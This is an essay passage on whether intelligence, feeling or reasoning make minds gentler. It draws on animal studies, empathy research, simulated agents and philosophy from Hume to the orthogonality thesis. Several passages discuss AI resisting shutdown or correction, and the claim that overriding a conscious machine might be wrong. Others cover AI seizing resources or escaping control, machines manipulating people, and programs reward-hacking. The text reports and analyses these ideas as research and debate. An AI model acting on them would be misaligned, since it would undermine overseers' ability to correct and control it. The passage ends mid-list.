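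Domestic animals became more docile while their brains shrank, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger brains made animals gentler. This doesn't show that a small brain makes an animal docile, since an animal that people feed and protect from wolves may have less use for brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, whatever its temperament.

The Siberian foxes are an exception to the pattern. Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes and reported in 2021 that the tame line did not have smaller brains. Both the tame and the aggressive lines had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes, in many of the same regions. Breeding for opposite temperaments had changed the brain in similar ways, so brain size would not predict which line is aggressive.

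A smaller brain does not always mean worse learning, either. Domestic guinea pigs have brains about 13% smaller than those of wild cavies, but in 2010 Lars Lewejohann and colleagues found that the guinea pigs learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool of water faster. As with the foxes, the calmer animals may have had an advantage because people ran the test.

### A baboon troop with milder habits

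Aggression can also change too fast for breeding to explain it. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes a troop of olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve. In the early 1980s, some of the troop's males began visiting a tourist lodge's rubbish pit at dawn, where they had to compete with another troop for food. These males were more aggressive than those that stayed away. Infected meat in the pit then caused a tuberculosis outbreak, and by 1986 all the males that visited the pit had died. They had made up 46% of the troop's adult males, and no other member of the troop died of the disease.

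The survivors were unusually mild. Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence and join another, and by 1993 no adult male from the time of the outbreak remained. Sapolsky and Share observed the replacements until 1996 and compared them with males in a troop about 50 kilometres away and with the original troop's males before the outbreak.

The replacements were involved in aggression about as often as males in the comparison groups, but they fought more with males close to their own rank and directed less aggression at females and at males far below them in rank. They also spent more time grooming with females. Low-ranking males in the original troop had raised levels of stress hormones before the outbreak, but low-ranking males in the 1990s did not.

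Sapolsky and Share considered several explanations:

- **The habits were genetic.** The new males came from many different troops, so they can't have inherited them from the survivors.
- **Mild males chose this troop.** New arrivals attacked and displaced females as often as new arrivals elsewhere did, so they don't seem to have been milder to begin with.
- **There were too few males to compete much.** The troop had about two females per male. Data from five other studies of troops with at least that ratio looked more like the comparison groups.
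- **Residents taught newcomers the rules.** Neither males nor females treated a newcomer differently depending on how he had just behaved.

Females in this troop groomed newcomers sooner and sat near them more often than females in other troops did. The newcomers may have become milder in response or copied the resident males. Sapolsky and Share could not tell which, and they had evidence on only five newly arrived males in this troop and twelve in the others.

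There is no reason to think this troop attracted cleverer baboons. Cognitive capacity may still have played a part, because a male has to notice how others behave to adjust to it, but the same ability would help him adjust to a harsh troop. Sapolsky and Share mention a similar case in which young rhesus monkeys became more conciliatory after living with stumptail macaques, a milder species. Social learning makes aggression easier to change, and whether it rises or falls depends on how the animal's companions behave.

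High-ranking males harassed the weakest males less often, but males still competed for rank. They had as many dominance encounters as males in the comparison groups, and the top male held his position for about a year, as top males do elsewhere.

### Are bonobos really gentler than chimpanzees?

Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Richard Wrangham argued in 2012 that bonobos, the usual example of a peaceful ape, had domesticated themselves. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where they don't compete with gorillas for food. Hare and his colleagues suggested that steadier food let females stay together and support each other, so males gained little by bullying them. Less aggressive males would then have left more offspring. Bonobos' smaller skulls and teeth, and their playfulness as adults, would be side effects of this selection, like those in domestic animals.

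Bonobos live in remote swamp forest, however, and Zimmer (2024) notes in *The New York Times* that their reputation rested on little data. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, collected better data by following one male at a time, often all day, and recording every aggressive act he was involved in. They followed 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and used records of 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. Their totals work out as follows:

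| Aggressive acts per 1,000 hours | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All acts involving the male | 255 | 89 |
| Acts with physical contact | 38 | 14 |
| By the male against another male | 86 | 27 |
| By the male against a female | 8 | 29 |
| By a female against the male | 40 | 2 |

Male bonobos were involved in nearly three times as much aggression as male chimpanzees. Most of the bonobos' aggression was between males, and they directed much less at females than chimpanzees did. Bonobo fights are also milder. Researchers have no confirmed case of a bonobo killing another, whereas male chimpanzees raid their neighbours and sometimes kill members of their own group.

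So which species is more aggressive depends on whether one counts fights or deaths. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may fight less often out of caution, because their fights are more dangerous. Coalitions were involved in 13% of male chimpanzees' attacks but only 1% of the bonobos' attacks, so a chimpanzee that starts a fight may face several opponents. In the Hawk-Dove game, the share of animals that play Hawk is V/C, where V is the value of the resource and C is the harm from losing a fight. If the resource is worth 4, and allies raise the harm from 10 to 20, the share of Hawks falls from 40% to 20%.

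The findings are mixed for the self-domestication hypothesis. It predicts the low aggression towards females. But the original paper also held that "male aggression towards females and other males hurts fitness", and at Kokolopori the males who made the most attacks involving physical contact mated more. Two of them fathered 80% of the offspring sired by males in the study. Natural selection may still have acted against severe violence in bonobos, but not against frequent scuffles. The hypothesis is mainly about reactive aggression, which Mouginot and colleagues did not separate from proactive aggression. Their study also covered only five communities at two sites, and another pair of sites might give a different ratio.

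Whether or not male bonobos became less aggressive, their competitive drive doesn't seem weak. They have steeper dominance hierarchies than male chimpanzees, and a few males father a larger share of the young.

Intelligence would not easily explain why chimpanzees, but not bonobos, regularly kill their own kind. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave both species a large set of tests. Chimpanzees did better on those about tools and physical causes, and bonobos did better on some of those about what others see or intend. Neither species was cleverer overall.

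### Temperament and cognitive capacity as separate variables

In these cases, aggression rose or fell because of which animals breeders or disease removed, how the females treated newcomers, or how dangerous it was to start a fight. None of the changes required an increase in cognitive capacity. The simplest reading is that temperament and cognitive capacity are separate variables, and that neither predicts the other well.

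Calm animals often do better in cognitive tests, as the foxes and perhaps the guinea pigs did, so gentleness could correlate with apparent intelligence even if intelligence has no effect on aggression. Researchers who find that the gentlest animals in a sample score highest would need to check whether the others did worse because they were afraid of the apparatus or the experimenter.

The fox experiment shows that foxes can be bred for tameness without being bred for intelligence, but it can't show whether breeding them for intelligence would make them tamer. Testing that would require breeding foxes only for how well they learn, keeping fearfulness the same in every generation, and then measuring how they treat each other. The guppies bred for large brains come closest to such an experiment, but their temperament changed too, so nobody knows whether the males were less aggressive because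 they thought better or because they were calmer.

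## Feeling: pain, fear and empathy

A calm guppy may feel different from a nervous one, not just behave differently. That raises the two claims about sentience, that agents which feel more fight less and compete less. Evidence about cognitive capacity can't settle these claims, because an animal might feel intense pain but be unable to plan beyond the next minute, while a chess program plans well and presumably feels nothing.

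Fear of injury is the simplest way for feeling to restrain aggression, but it protects only dangerous rivals. An animal that finds another's distress unpleasant has a reason to spare weak rivals too.

Attachment can restrain aggression towards some animals and increase it towards others. James Burkett and colleagues reported in 2016 that prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, groom a partner that has just received electric shocks but don't groom a stranger that has been shocked. Male prairie voles become much more aggressive towards strangers after mating.

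Guilt is harder to find outside humans. In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz found that the "guilty look" many owners see in dogs that have misbehaved depended on whether the owner scolded the dog, not on whether the dog had done anything wrong.

### Rats that avoid shocking another rat

The best evidence that animals dislike harming each other comes from experiments in which the harm is a side effect of getting food. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, trained rats to press either of two levers for a sucrose pellet. One lever took twice as much force to press as the other. Each rat then received four foot shocks so that it knew what a shock felt like.

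Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers changed what that lever did. It still delivered a pellet, but it also gave a one-second shock to the rat's cagemate, which was behind a perforated transparent divider. The rat then made 20 free choices a day for three days. The researchers repeated the experiment with several variations and counted how many rats switched levers more than chance would explain:

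| Group | Rats | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks the cagemate | 24 | 9 |
| No shocks | 14 | 1 |
| Cagemate gets shocks unrelated to the lever | 8 | 0 |
| Shock lever pays 2 pellets, other lever pays 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Shock lever pays 3 pellets, other lever pays 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Rat has never had a shock itself | 14 | 2 |
| Neighbour is a stranger | 12 | 2 |

The nine switchers in the main group reduced their use of the shock lever by 25% to 80%. A few rats sometimes pressed neither lever, and one passed up 32 of its 60 choices, along with the pellets. No rats switched when the cagemate received similar shocks at unrelated times, so the rats were responding to the results of their own actions.

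In the main experiment, rats lost no food by switching levers. When the shock lever delivered two pellets, some rats gave up one of them to spare the neighbour, but no rat gave up two. The groups were too small to show exactly how much food a rat would give up, but the rats' reluctance to cause harm clearly had a limit. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later replication by Hess and colleagues in which rats faced a harder choice, between food with a shock to the neighbour and no food at all. Females delivered more shocks than males, whereas the original experiment had shown no difference between the sexes.

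Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues point out that a selfish motive would be enough to explain the switching, so it doesn't show that the rats cared about their neighbours. The neighbour's reaction may remind a rat of its own shocks, and so frighten it or put it in an unpleasant state that it wants to end. Rats will also switch levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light.

The other results don't settle whether the rats switched for selfish reasons. Rats that had never had a shock barely switched, which fits the selfish explanation, but they may have cared about the neighbour without knowing what a shock was like. Switching also fell when the researchers used a drug to silence part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds both to a rat's own pain and to another's. This suggests that switching depends on sharing the neighbour's distress, but a rat could share that distress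 and switch only to relieve its own.

Adding a third lever that closed a soundproof door might distinguish between the two explanations. A rat that minded only the squealing should close the door and go back to its preferred lever. In similar experiments with people, some helped a suffering stranger only if they would otherwise have to watch, while others helped even when they could leave.

The difference would matter a great deal to a victim that was silent or too far away to be heard, but hardly at all to a neighbour whose squeals the other rat can hear. The rats were also not in conflict, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a rival's distress would restrain an animal during a fight.

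### When pain and frustration start fights

Shocks to the feet can also make rats attack each other. In 1962 Roger Ulrich and Nathan Azrin put pairs of rats in a small chamber and shocked them through the floor. The rats fought whether or not they already knew each other, and they also attacked a guinea pig that didn't fight back. Creer, Hitzing and Schaeffer, in *Classical conditioning of reflexive fighting*, note that shocked rats fight without any training.

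In the lever experiment, a shock to one rat made another rat more careful, but in the chamber both rats were in pain and neither could leave. The shocked rats mostly bit at each other's heads, which is more typical of an intruder defending itself than of a dominant male attacking. This looks like reactive aggression, driven by pain or fear rather than by anything the rats could win.

Learning can make pain-induced aggression worse. Creer and colleagues sounded a buzzer along with the shocks, and the rats began to fight when they heard it. An animal that couldn't learn the connection would have fought only when it was in pain.

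Disappointment can have a similar effect. Azrin (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes experiments in which he and his colleagues stopped giving pigeons a food reward that the birds had come to expect. The pigeons attacked another pigeon nearby. An animal must anticipate a reward to be frustrated by not getting it, so some cognitive capacity is part of the cause of this aggression too.

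Winning can also be pleasant, or at least rewarding. *Emotion in animal contests* (Crump, Bethell and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which mice learned to perform a task for the chance to attack a submissive opponent. They worked less for an opponent that didn't submit, so they seem to have valued winning as well as fighting. Mice, hamsters and green anole lizards also come to prefer places where they have won. This is the clearest way for feeling to strengthen competitive drive, because an animal that enjoys winning has a reason to compete even when it doesn't need the food or territory.

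### Emotion as a way of assessing contests

Crump and colleagues propose that animals use emotion to assess contests. They define emotions as short-term states caused by rewards, punishments or signs of either, and moods as the running average of emotions over time. On their account, an animal in a contest has to weigh things as different as the value of a shell and the danger of a bite, and emotion puts them on a single scale from good to bad. Hungry goldfish, for example, tolerate more electric shocks to reach food than well-fed ones do.

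An animal attacks or keeps fighting if the overall balance is positive, and gives up if it turns negative enough. Anger feels unpleasant to people, but Crump and colleagues class it as positive because it drives an animal towards its target. They make an exception for cornered animals, which may attack in a negative state because they can't escape.

Moods would then explain why winners tend to keep winning, because a win leaves an animal more optimistic about the next contest. In several species, dominant animals respond to an ambiguous signal as if they expect a reward, while rats that have lost repeatedly respond as if they don't.

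Unlike most models of contests, this account predicts that if mood carries over from one situation to another, events unrelated to a contest should change how an animal fights. Suppose a pig values some food at 5 and estimates the harm from fighting over it at 6. It should walk away. But if an unrelated treat has put it in a good mood, it may expect the harm to be only 4, and attack. Crump and colleagues predict that irrelevant rewards will generally raise aggression and irrelevant punishments will lower it, especially when an animal knows little about its rival.

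The evidence so far is suggestive at best. Male speckled wood butterflies are more aggressive after meeting females, and daffodil cichlids, a kind of fish, are less aggressive after seeing a predator. But a female nearby makes a territory more valuable, and a predator makes fighting more dangerous, so neither event is irrelevant to fighting. Antidepressants, which might seem a cleaner test, had mixed effects in fish, with one raising aggression and another lowering it.

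The shocked rats look like a counterexample, because an irrelevant punishment made them fight. Crump and colleagues could reasonably reply that the rats were cornered, but with that exception almost any result could fit the theory unless researchers decide in advance what counts as cornered. They could, for example, shock animals and then give some of them a way out before they meet a rival. If the theory is right, those with an exit will fight less than animals that were not shocked.

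If Crump and colleagues are right, there is no reason to expect animals with stronger emotions to be gentler in general. Fear would make them quit sooner, but the prospect of a reward would make them attack sooner, and a good mood would make them more aggressive.

The account also doesn't show that the animals feel anything, since its definition of emotion doesn't require conscious feeling. Crump and colleagues cite an experiment in which Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those shown happy faces poured more of a new drink, drank more of it and would pay more for it, yet they reported feeling no different. The result supports Marian Dawkins's objection to inferring feelings from emotional reactions.

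### Understanding feelings without caring about them

Empathy can mean recognising what someone else feels (cognitive empathy) or sharing the feeling (affective empathy). A torturer might use cognitive empathy to find out what hurts most.

Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, is the standard example of how cognitive and affective empathy can separate. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* traces the idea to early descriptions of an "emotion paradox", in which psychopathic people understand emotional information well but don't let it guide what they do.

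Some evidence from prisons supports this. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (2022) reports a test in which inmates judged emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The correlation between their scores and their level of psychopathy was 0.087, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even if that correlation were real, psychopathy would account for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

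The wider evidence suggests that the popular picture of psychopaths, as people who read others' feelings perfectly but share none of them, is too simple. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* reports that two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with a slightly larger deficit in affective empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) cites work by Larsen and colleagues, who found no consistent evidence of a deficit in either kind.

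The distinction between the two abilities doesn't depend on that explanation. In the prison study, callous inmates were about as good at recognising emotions as the others, which suggests that recognising emotions isn't enough to make someone considerate. The children who led the bullying in the study by Sutton and colleagues are a similar case. Still, naming the emotion in a photograph takes only a fairly shallow understanding, and a much deeper one might have a different effect.

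### Would complete understanding prevent harm?

Pearce thinks that it would. He accepts that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care, but he regards this as a gap in their knowledge. His argument has roughly three steps:

1. A mind that understood everything would understand what experiences are like, as well as how brains and bodies work.
2. To represent another being's pain adequately, a mind has to feel that pain, or something very close to it.
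3. A mind that feels others' pain as its own can't wantonly hurt them.

His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He imagines a superintelligence with a far more powerful version, which would experience every thought and feeling of every sentient being.

If the argument holds, empathy should reduce competitive drive as well as aggression. A mind that felt a rival's disappointment as strongly as its own pleasure would gain nothing, on balance, by taking a prize they both wanted equally.

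The second step is doubtful. A surgeon who once had kidney stones knows what they feel like, but she doesn't have to be in pain while treating a patient who has them. Pearce could reply that her memory is a poor copy and that full understanding requires real pain. But then a mind could lack full understanding and still predict what people will do, persuade them and outbid them.

In a comment on Pearce's essay, G Gordon Worley III objects that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would model other minds as humans do, by reusing the machinery that produces its own feelings, when an artificial mind might do it another way. A reply to the comment accepts that an AI without feelings could take over the world, but argues that it would not be a "full-spectrum" intelligence because it could not understand every point of view. This defends the argument by making empathy part of the definition of intelligence,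 but it gives no reason to expect empathy in the AI systems that people actually build. Pearce also says that a machine without feelings could be either kind or cruel.

The third step has problems too. A mind that felt its victim's pain would want the pain to stop, but it could end it by ignoring the victim or killing it quickly. The word "wantonly" also limits the conclusion to pointless harm. A mind might share a rival's pain and still decide the prize was worth it, much as the rats did when the shock lever delivered three pellets.

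Pearce's conclusion also applies only to complete understanding. He expects that most people would find it traumatic to read each other's minds, because so many of our thoughts are unkind, and that most relationships would end as a result. So even if perfect understanding made a mind benevolent, a moderate improvement in understanding might make it more hostile.

### From noticing a need to acting on it

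Pearce's argument assumes, without saying so, that an agent that represents pain will be moved to relieve it. The assumption is easy to miss because most people go from one to the other automatically. In software, researchers can separate the two and observe the results.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained simple agents whose only goal was to keep their own energy at a healthy level. In the simplest task, one agent had all the food and its partner could only wait. At each step, the agent with the food could eat it or pass it to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

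The researchers gave each agent a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from a healthy state, and rewarded it for reducing that number. An agent with high energy had a drive of about 0.05, and one with low energy had a drive of about 3. They then compared agents that could see their partner's energy with agents whose drive included half of their partner's drive.

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the agent can only see that its partner's energy is low, its own drive is 0.05, and passing the food can't reduce it. If the agent's drive also includes half of its partner's drive of 3, the total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.55. Passing the food reduces that to about 0.08, as long as the agent's own energy doesn't drop in the meantime.

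Agents learned to feed their partner when they shared its drive, but let it starve when they could only see its need. In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food to its partner and infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression". Pairs lasted about 342 steps when the agent only inferred its partner's state, about 2,147 when the inferred state also affected its own drive, and about 2,812 when the agent both observed the state and shared the drive. Knowing the partner's state helped only when that state affected the agent's own drive.

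Unsurprisingly, agents help when their designers reward them for it, but accurate knowledge of another's need didn't produce help by itself. This was true even in a third task, where an accident could immobilise either agent and leave it dependent on the other for food, so both could benefit from helping. A more capable learner might have discovered that benefit. But if the researchers had subtracted half of the partner's drive instead of adding it, the same knowledge would have given the agent a reason to keep its partner hungry.

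There is no reason to think these agents felt anything. They were helpful because of how their goals were linked, which suggests that software could behave as if it cared without being sentient. A sentient system without that link might not care at all.

### Proposals to give machines feelings

Some researchers think machines will need something like feelings to be safe. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that most work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour because it teaches machines to recognise emotions or perform sympathy. They think preventing this requires AI that is vulnerable and fully empathic. One of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, says in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

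A designer might give a machine internal variables that stand for its health, and have it try to keep them in balance. Harming someone would upset the balance. A robot vacuum cleaner already regulates itself in a similar way when it returns to its charger, as *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out, but few people would conclude that it suffers when its battery is low.

But vulnerability alone isn't enough to make agents care for others. All of Yoshida and Man's agents had energy levels to protect, and those without a shared drive still let their partners starve. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, acknowledge this result but argue that a vulnerable agent that looks far enough ahead will come to value others because its own future depends on them. A warehouse robot that needs other robots to keep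 the aisles clear has a reason to keep them running. It loses that reason if it can easily replace them, and it may have a reason to let them shut down if they all need the same charger.

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, reaches a similar conclusion from his theory that consciousness arises from the brain's simplified model of its own attention. He thinks people use similar models to understand each other. According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he believes that building such models into AI could make it cooperative, and that conscious AI would be safer than AI that isn't conscious. In an essay quoted by Futurism, he warned that a sociopathic machine able to make important decisions "would be powerfully dangerous". But a machine could also use a model of other minds to manipulate people, so his proposal still needs some reason for the machine to care about them.

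A more basic objection is that a being that can suffer has its own interests to defend. If switching a machine off would hurt or frighten it, it has a motive to stop anyone who tries. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues accept that a self-preserving agent might resist shutdown or correction, though they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that if AI systems were richly conscious, they would deserve rights, perhaps including some that conflict with human interests. People might then be wrong to override a machine that resisted them.

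No accepted test shows that any current AI system is sentient. Graziano thinks today's language models almost certainly lack genuine emotions because they have no autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate. According to an essay in Nautilus, consciousness is tied to living things' drive to stay alive, though computers could be conscious under other theories. Researchers can vary how strongly one program's goals depend on another's welfare, but because they don't agree on which theory is right, they can't vary how much a program feels and see whether it becomes less aggressive.

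## Whether reasoning changes what a mind wants: arguments from hypothetical minds

Yoshida and Man's agents could not question the goals the researchers gave them, but people sometimes drop a goal after thinking it over. If better reasoners did this more often, and tended to drop the goals that hurt others, greater cognitive capacity would weaken the competitive drive itself instead of only changing how an agent pursues its goals. Philosophers have mostly argued about this using imaginary minds, such as clever devils or a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

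### What reasoning can correct

David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reasoning alone can't move anyone to act. We use reasoning to work out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what he owes, but the total affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", and by passions he meant desires and emotions of every kind, including mild ones. He also thought that reason can't oppose an impulse, because only another impulse can do that and reason can't produce one.

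Hume thought a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Both mistakes are common in quarrels. A farmer who thinks his neighbour stole a cow will calm down when he finds the cow in a ditch. If the neighbour did steal it, the farmer may still realise that burning down the neighbour's barn won't bring it back. But if the farmer has made neither mistake and simply wants to hurt his neighbour, then on Hume's view he is not reasoning badly. Hume's own example is a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He added that choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger a slight discomfort is no more contrary to reason, so his view doesn't predict selfishness.

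He also explained why people believe reason controls their tempers. Some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are usually so calm that people mistake them for reason. A man who seems to have reasoned his way out of a feud may have wanted a quiet life all along. The Warwick experiments fit this picture fairly well, because high scorers cooperated more than low scorers, though both groups gave similar motives.

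### Singer's expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning can do more. Singer (2011), in *The Expanding Circle*, accepts that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and members of one's own community, but holds that it has become an ethic that people consciously choose and extend. The Prindle Institute (2016) explains how this is supposed to happen:

1. A person who wants her group to accept what she does has to give reasons for it.
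2. "Because I am me" won't persuade anyone else, so the reasons have to be disinterested, giving her own interests no extra weight.
3. Once people reason like this, they can ask why the interests of outsiders should count for less. Belonging to another tribe starts to look as arbitrary as being another person.

In *The drowning child and the expanding circle*, Singer credits the image of the circle to the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky. Lecky described human concern as spreading from the individual and the family, and eventually reaching other animals.

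The first step applies only to a mind that needs other people's agreement. A member of a raiding party has to justify his share of the loot to the other raiders, but not to the people they robbed. A mind that needed nobody's help would not have to justify anything. Singer could reply that the third step is about consistency, so it applies even to a mind that needs no one. Hume would ask why such a mind should care about being consistent. Many people do care, at least a little, and Singer's argument may work for them, but it gives no reason to expect that every possible mind would care.

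### Kant's intelligent devils

Immanuel Kant thought that peace doesn't require anyone to care about others. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that people could solve the problem of organising a state "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent".

Kant imagined a state made up of devils, each of whom needs laws to protect him but would secretly like to be exempt from them. A devil who steals still wants other thieves caught, so he will pay for a police force and testify against his neighbours, and they will testify against him. Kant argued that in a well-designed state these selfish aims hold each other in check, and the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

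The devils are peaceful without goodwill, and they still compete. Kant expected the same between nations. He thought trade would give states a selfish reason to prevent wars, and that a good peace would rest on an "equilibrium in liveliest competition". He contrasted this with the peace of despotism, which weakens everyone.

Cognitive capacity can reduce aggression in this way, because stupid devils might never see that they need laws. But this works only if the devils can restrain each other. If one becomes so much cleverer than the rest that he can defeat the police and all his neighbours together, he no longer needs the law's protection or has to fear it.

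### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis extends the idea of clever devils to minds with almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligence, a mind far more intelligent than any human, whose only final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is hard to deny under this narrow definition, because the same search for a good plan can serve opposite goals. A chess program that looks for the moves most likely to win needs only a small change to look for the moves most likely to lose, and it would be just as skilful at losing.

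Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs can move people to act without a desire. A highly intelligent agent might still have a stronger desire that overrides those beliefs, or might never acquire them.

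The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from the claim that a hostile superintelligence could exist to the much stronger claim that one is likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist physically as well as in mathematical theory, but this doesn't show how common each kind would be. How likely a mind is to have a particular goal depends on how it came about, whether through evolution or through training.

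Bostrom also argues that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, including survival and resources. He calls this instrumental convergence, and it is more relevant to behaviour than his first argument. The sand-counter can't count if someone switches it off, and more computers would help it check its total. Even an agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, and it would have no reason to stop unless checking meant losing something it cared about.

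An agent can therefore compete hard for resources without greed, ambition or any interest in beating others. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising when survival and resources would help them, which is a strong reason to doubt that competitive drive falls as cognitive capacity rises.

Wanting more resources is a weaker reason to expect violence than to expect competition. An agent that wants more electricity can buy it, and may prefer to if its neighbours could fight back. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that faces others of similar power. Some final goals, such as leaving other creatures alone, also rule out taking things from them.

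### Would a cleverer mind reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence, the kind people have, also includes the ability to consider whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess against a young child may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal. But they think that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that such a machine could reconsider its goals.

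Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual account of AI risk, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but it could never come to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and exclude the third.

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis by separating ability from motive. The program could have the third thought, and even write an excellent essay about it, without wanting to act on it. Suppose it considers giving up Go to look after orphans. If it judges that change by its present goal, it will reject the idea, even if it understands it fully, because it will expect to win fewer games.

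This reply works well for a mind with one fixed goal, but human minds don't have just one. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. That seems too narrow, since people do abandon religions and careers they once valued for their own sake. They may do so because they have many goals, and reflection can show them that pursuing one interferes too much with the others. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, observes that existing computer programs have competing goals too.

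If so, reflection could make a mind gentler when concern for others is already among its goals. It could also make such a mind less gentle. A politician who thinks hard about the conflict between his friendships and his career may decide that he has been too loyal to his friends.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis also appeal to evidence about people. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning what is true and learning what is right depend on each other, so that a highly intelligent machine would normally acquire moral abilities too. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, though the evidence for those deficits is mixed. Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were committed Nazis, and many other leading scientists were Jewish,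 so persecution gave them a reason to oppose the regime regardless of their intelligence.

Dung's own evidence comes from software. Programmers can train a system to maximise almost any score, and some game-playing programs have learned to circle indefinitely to collect points instead of playing as intended. He leaves open whether a system could learn the much wider abilities of a superintelligence while pursuing such a simple goal.

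### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that cruelty is wrong much as it discovers a theorem. Dung examines an argument of this kind from the mathematician Olle Häggström, which has three premises:

- There are objective moral truths.
- A sufficiently intelligent mind could know them.
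- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Together, these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would want to act morally. The third premise is called moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which the motivation can fail or occurs only in psychologically normal people.

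Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't make a superintelligence safe. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor could give excellent ethical advice but feel no inclination to follow it. They say that she isn't sincerely making moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" only to report what other people mean by them. A machine might likewise state that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, even if internalists are right that it hasn't made a moral judgement.

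A moral realist can reply that the machine isn't really a superintelligence, because it is ignorant of an important kind of truth. Like the similar defence of Pearce's argument, this reply only changes the definition of superintelligence. A machine could still plan extremely well without moral knowledge.

Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. A realist can reasonably call this irrational, but the man may still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

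A moral superintelligence might still harm people, because most moral views permit some use of force, for example to protect a victim. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that humanity's extinction would be for the best, though they don't advocate it.

### Would visiting aliens be peaceful?

Some people think that any aliens able to reach Earth would be peaceful, because violent civilisations would destroy themselves before learning to travel between stars. Lincoln Cannon similarly doubts that humanity could survive long enough to become something much more capable without also becoming more benevolent.

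The argument about aliens relies on selection. Suppose 1,000 civilisations, half warlike and half peaceful, invent weapons powerful enough to destroy their makers. If 1% of the warlike ones and 20% of the peaceful ones survive to build starships, 5 warlike and 100 peaceful civilisations remain. About 95% of the survivors are then peaceful, even though no civilisation has become gentler. The baboon troop in the Masai Mara became milder in a similar way at first, when tuberculosis killed its most aggressive males.

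In this argument, intelligence makes weapons possible, and some civilisations destroy themselves with them. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that intelligence makes minds gentle.

The argument has other gaps:

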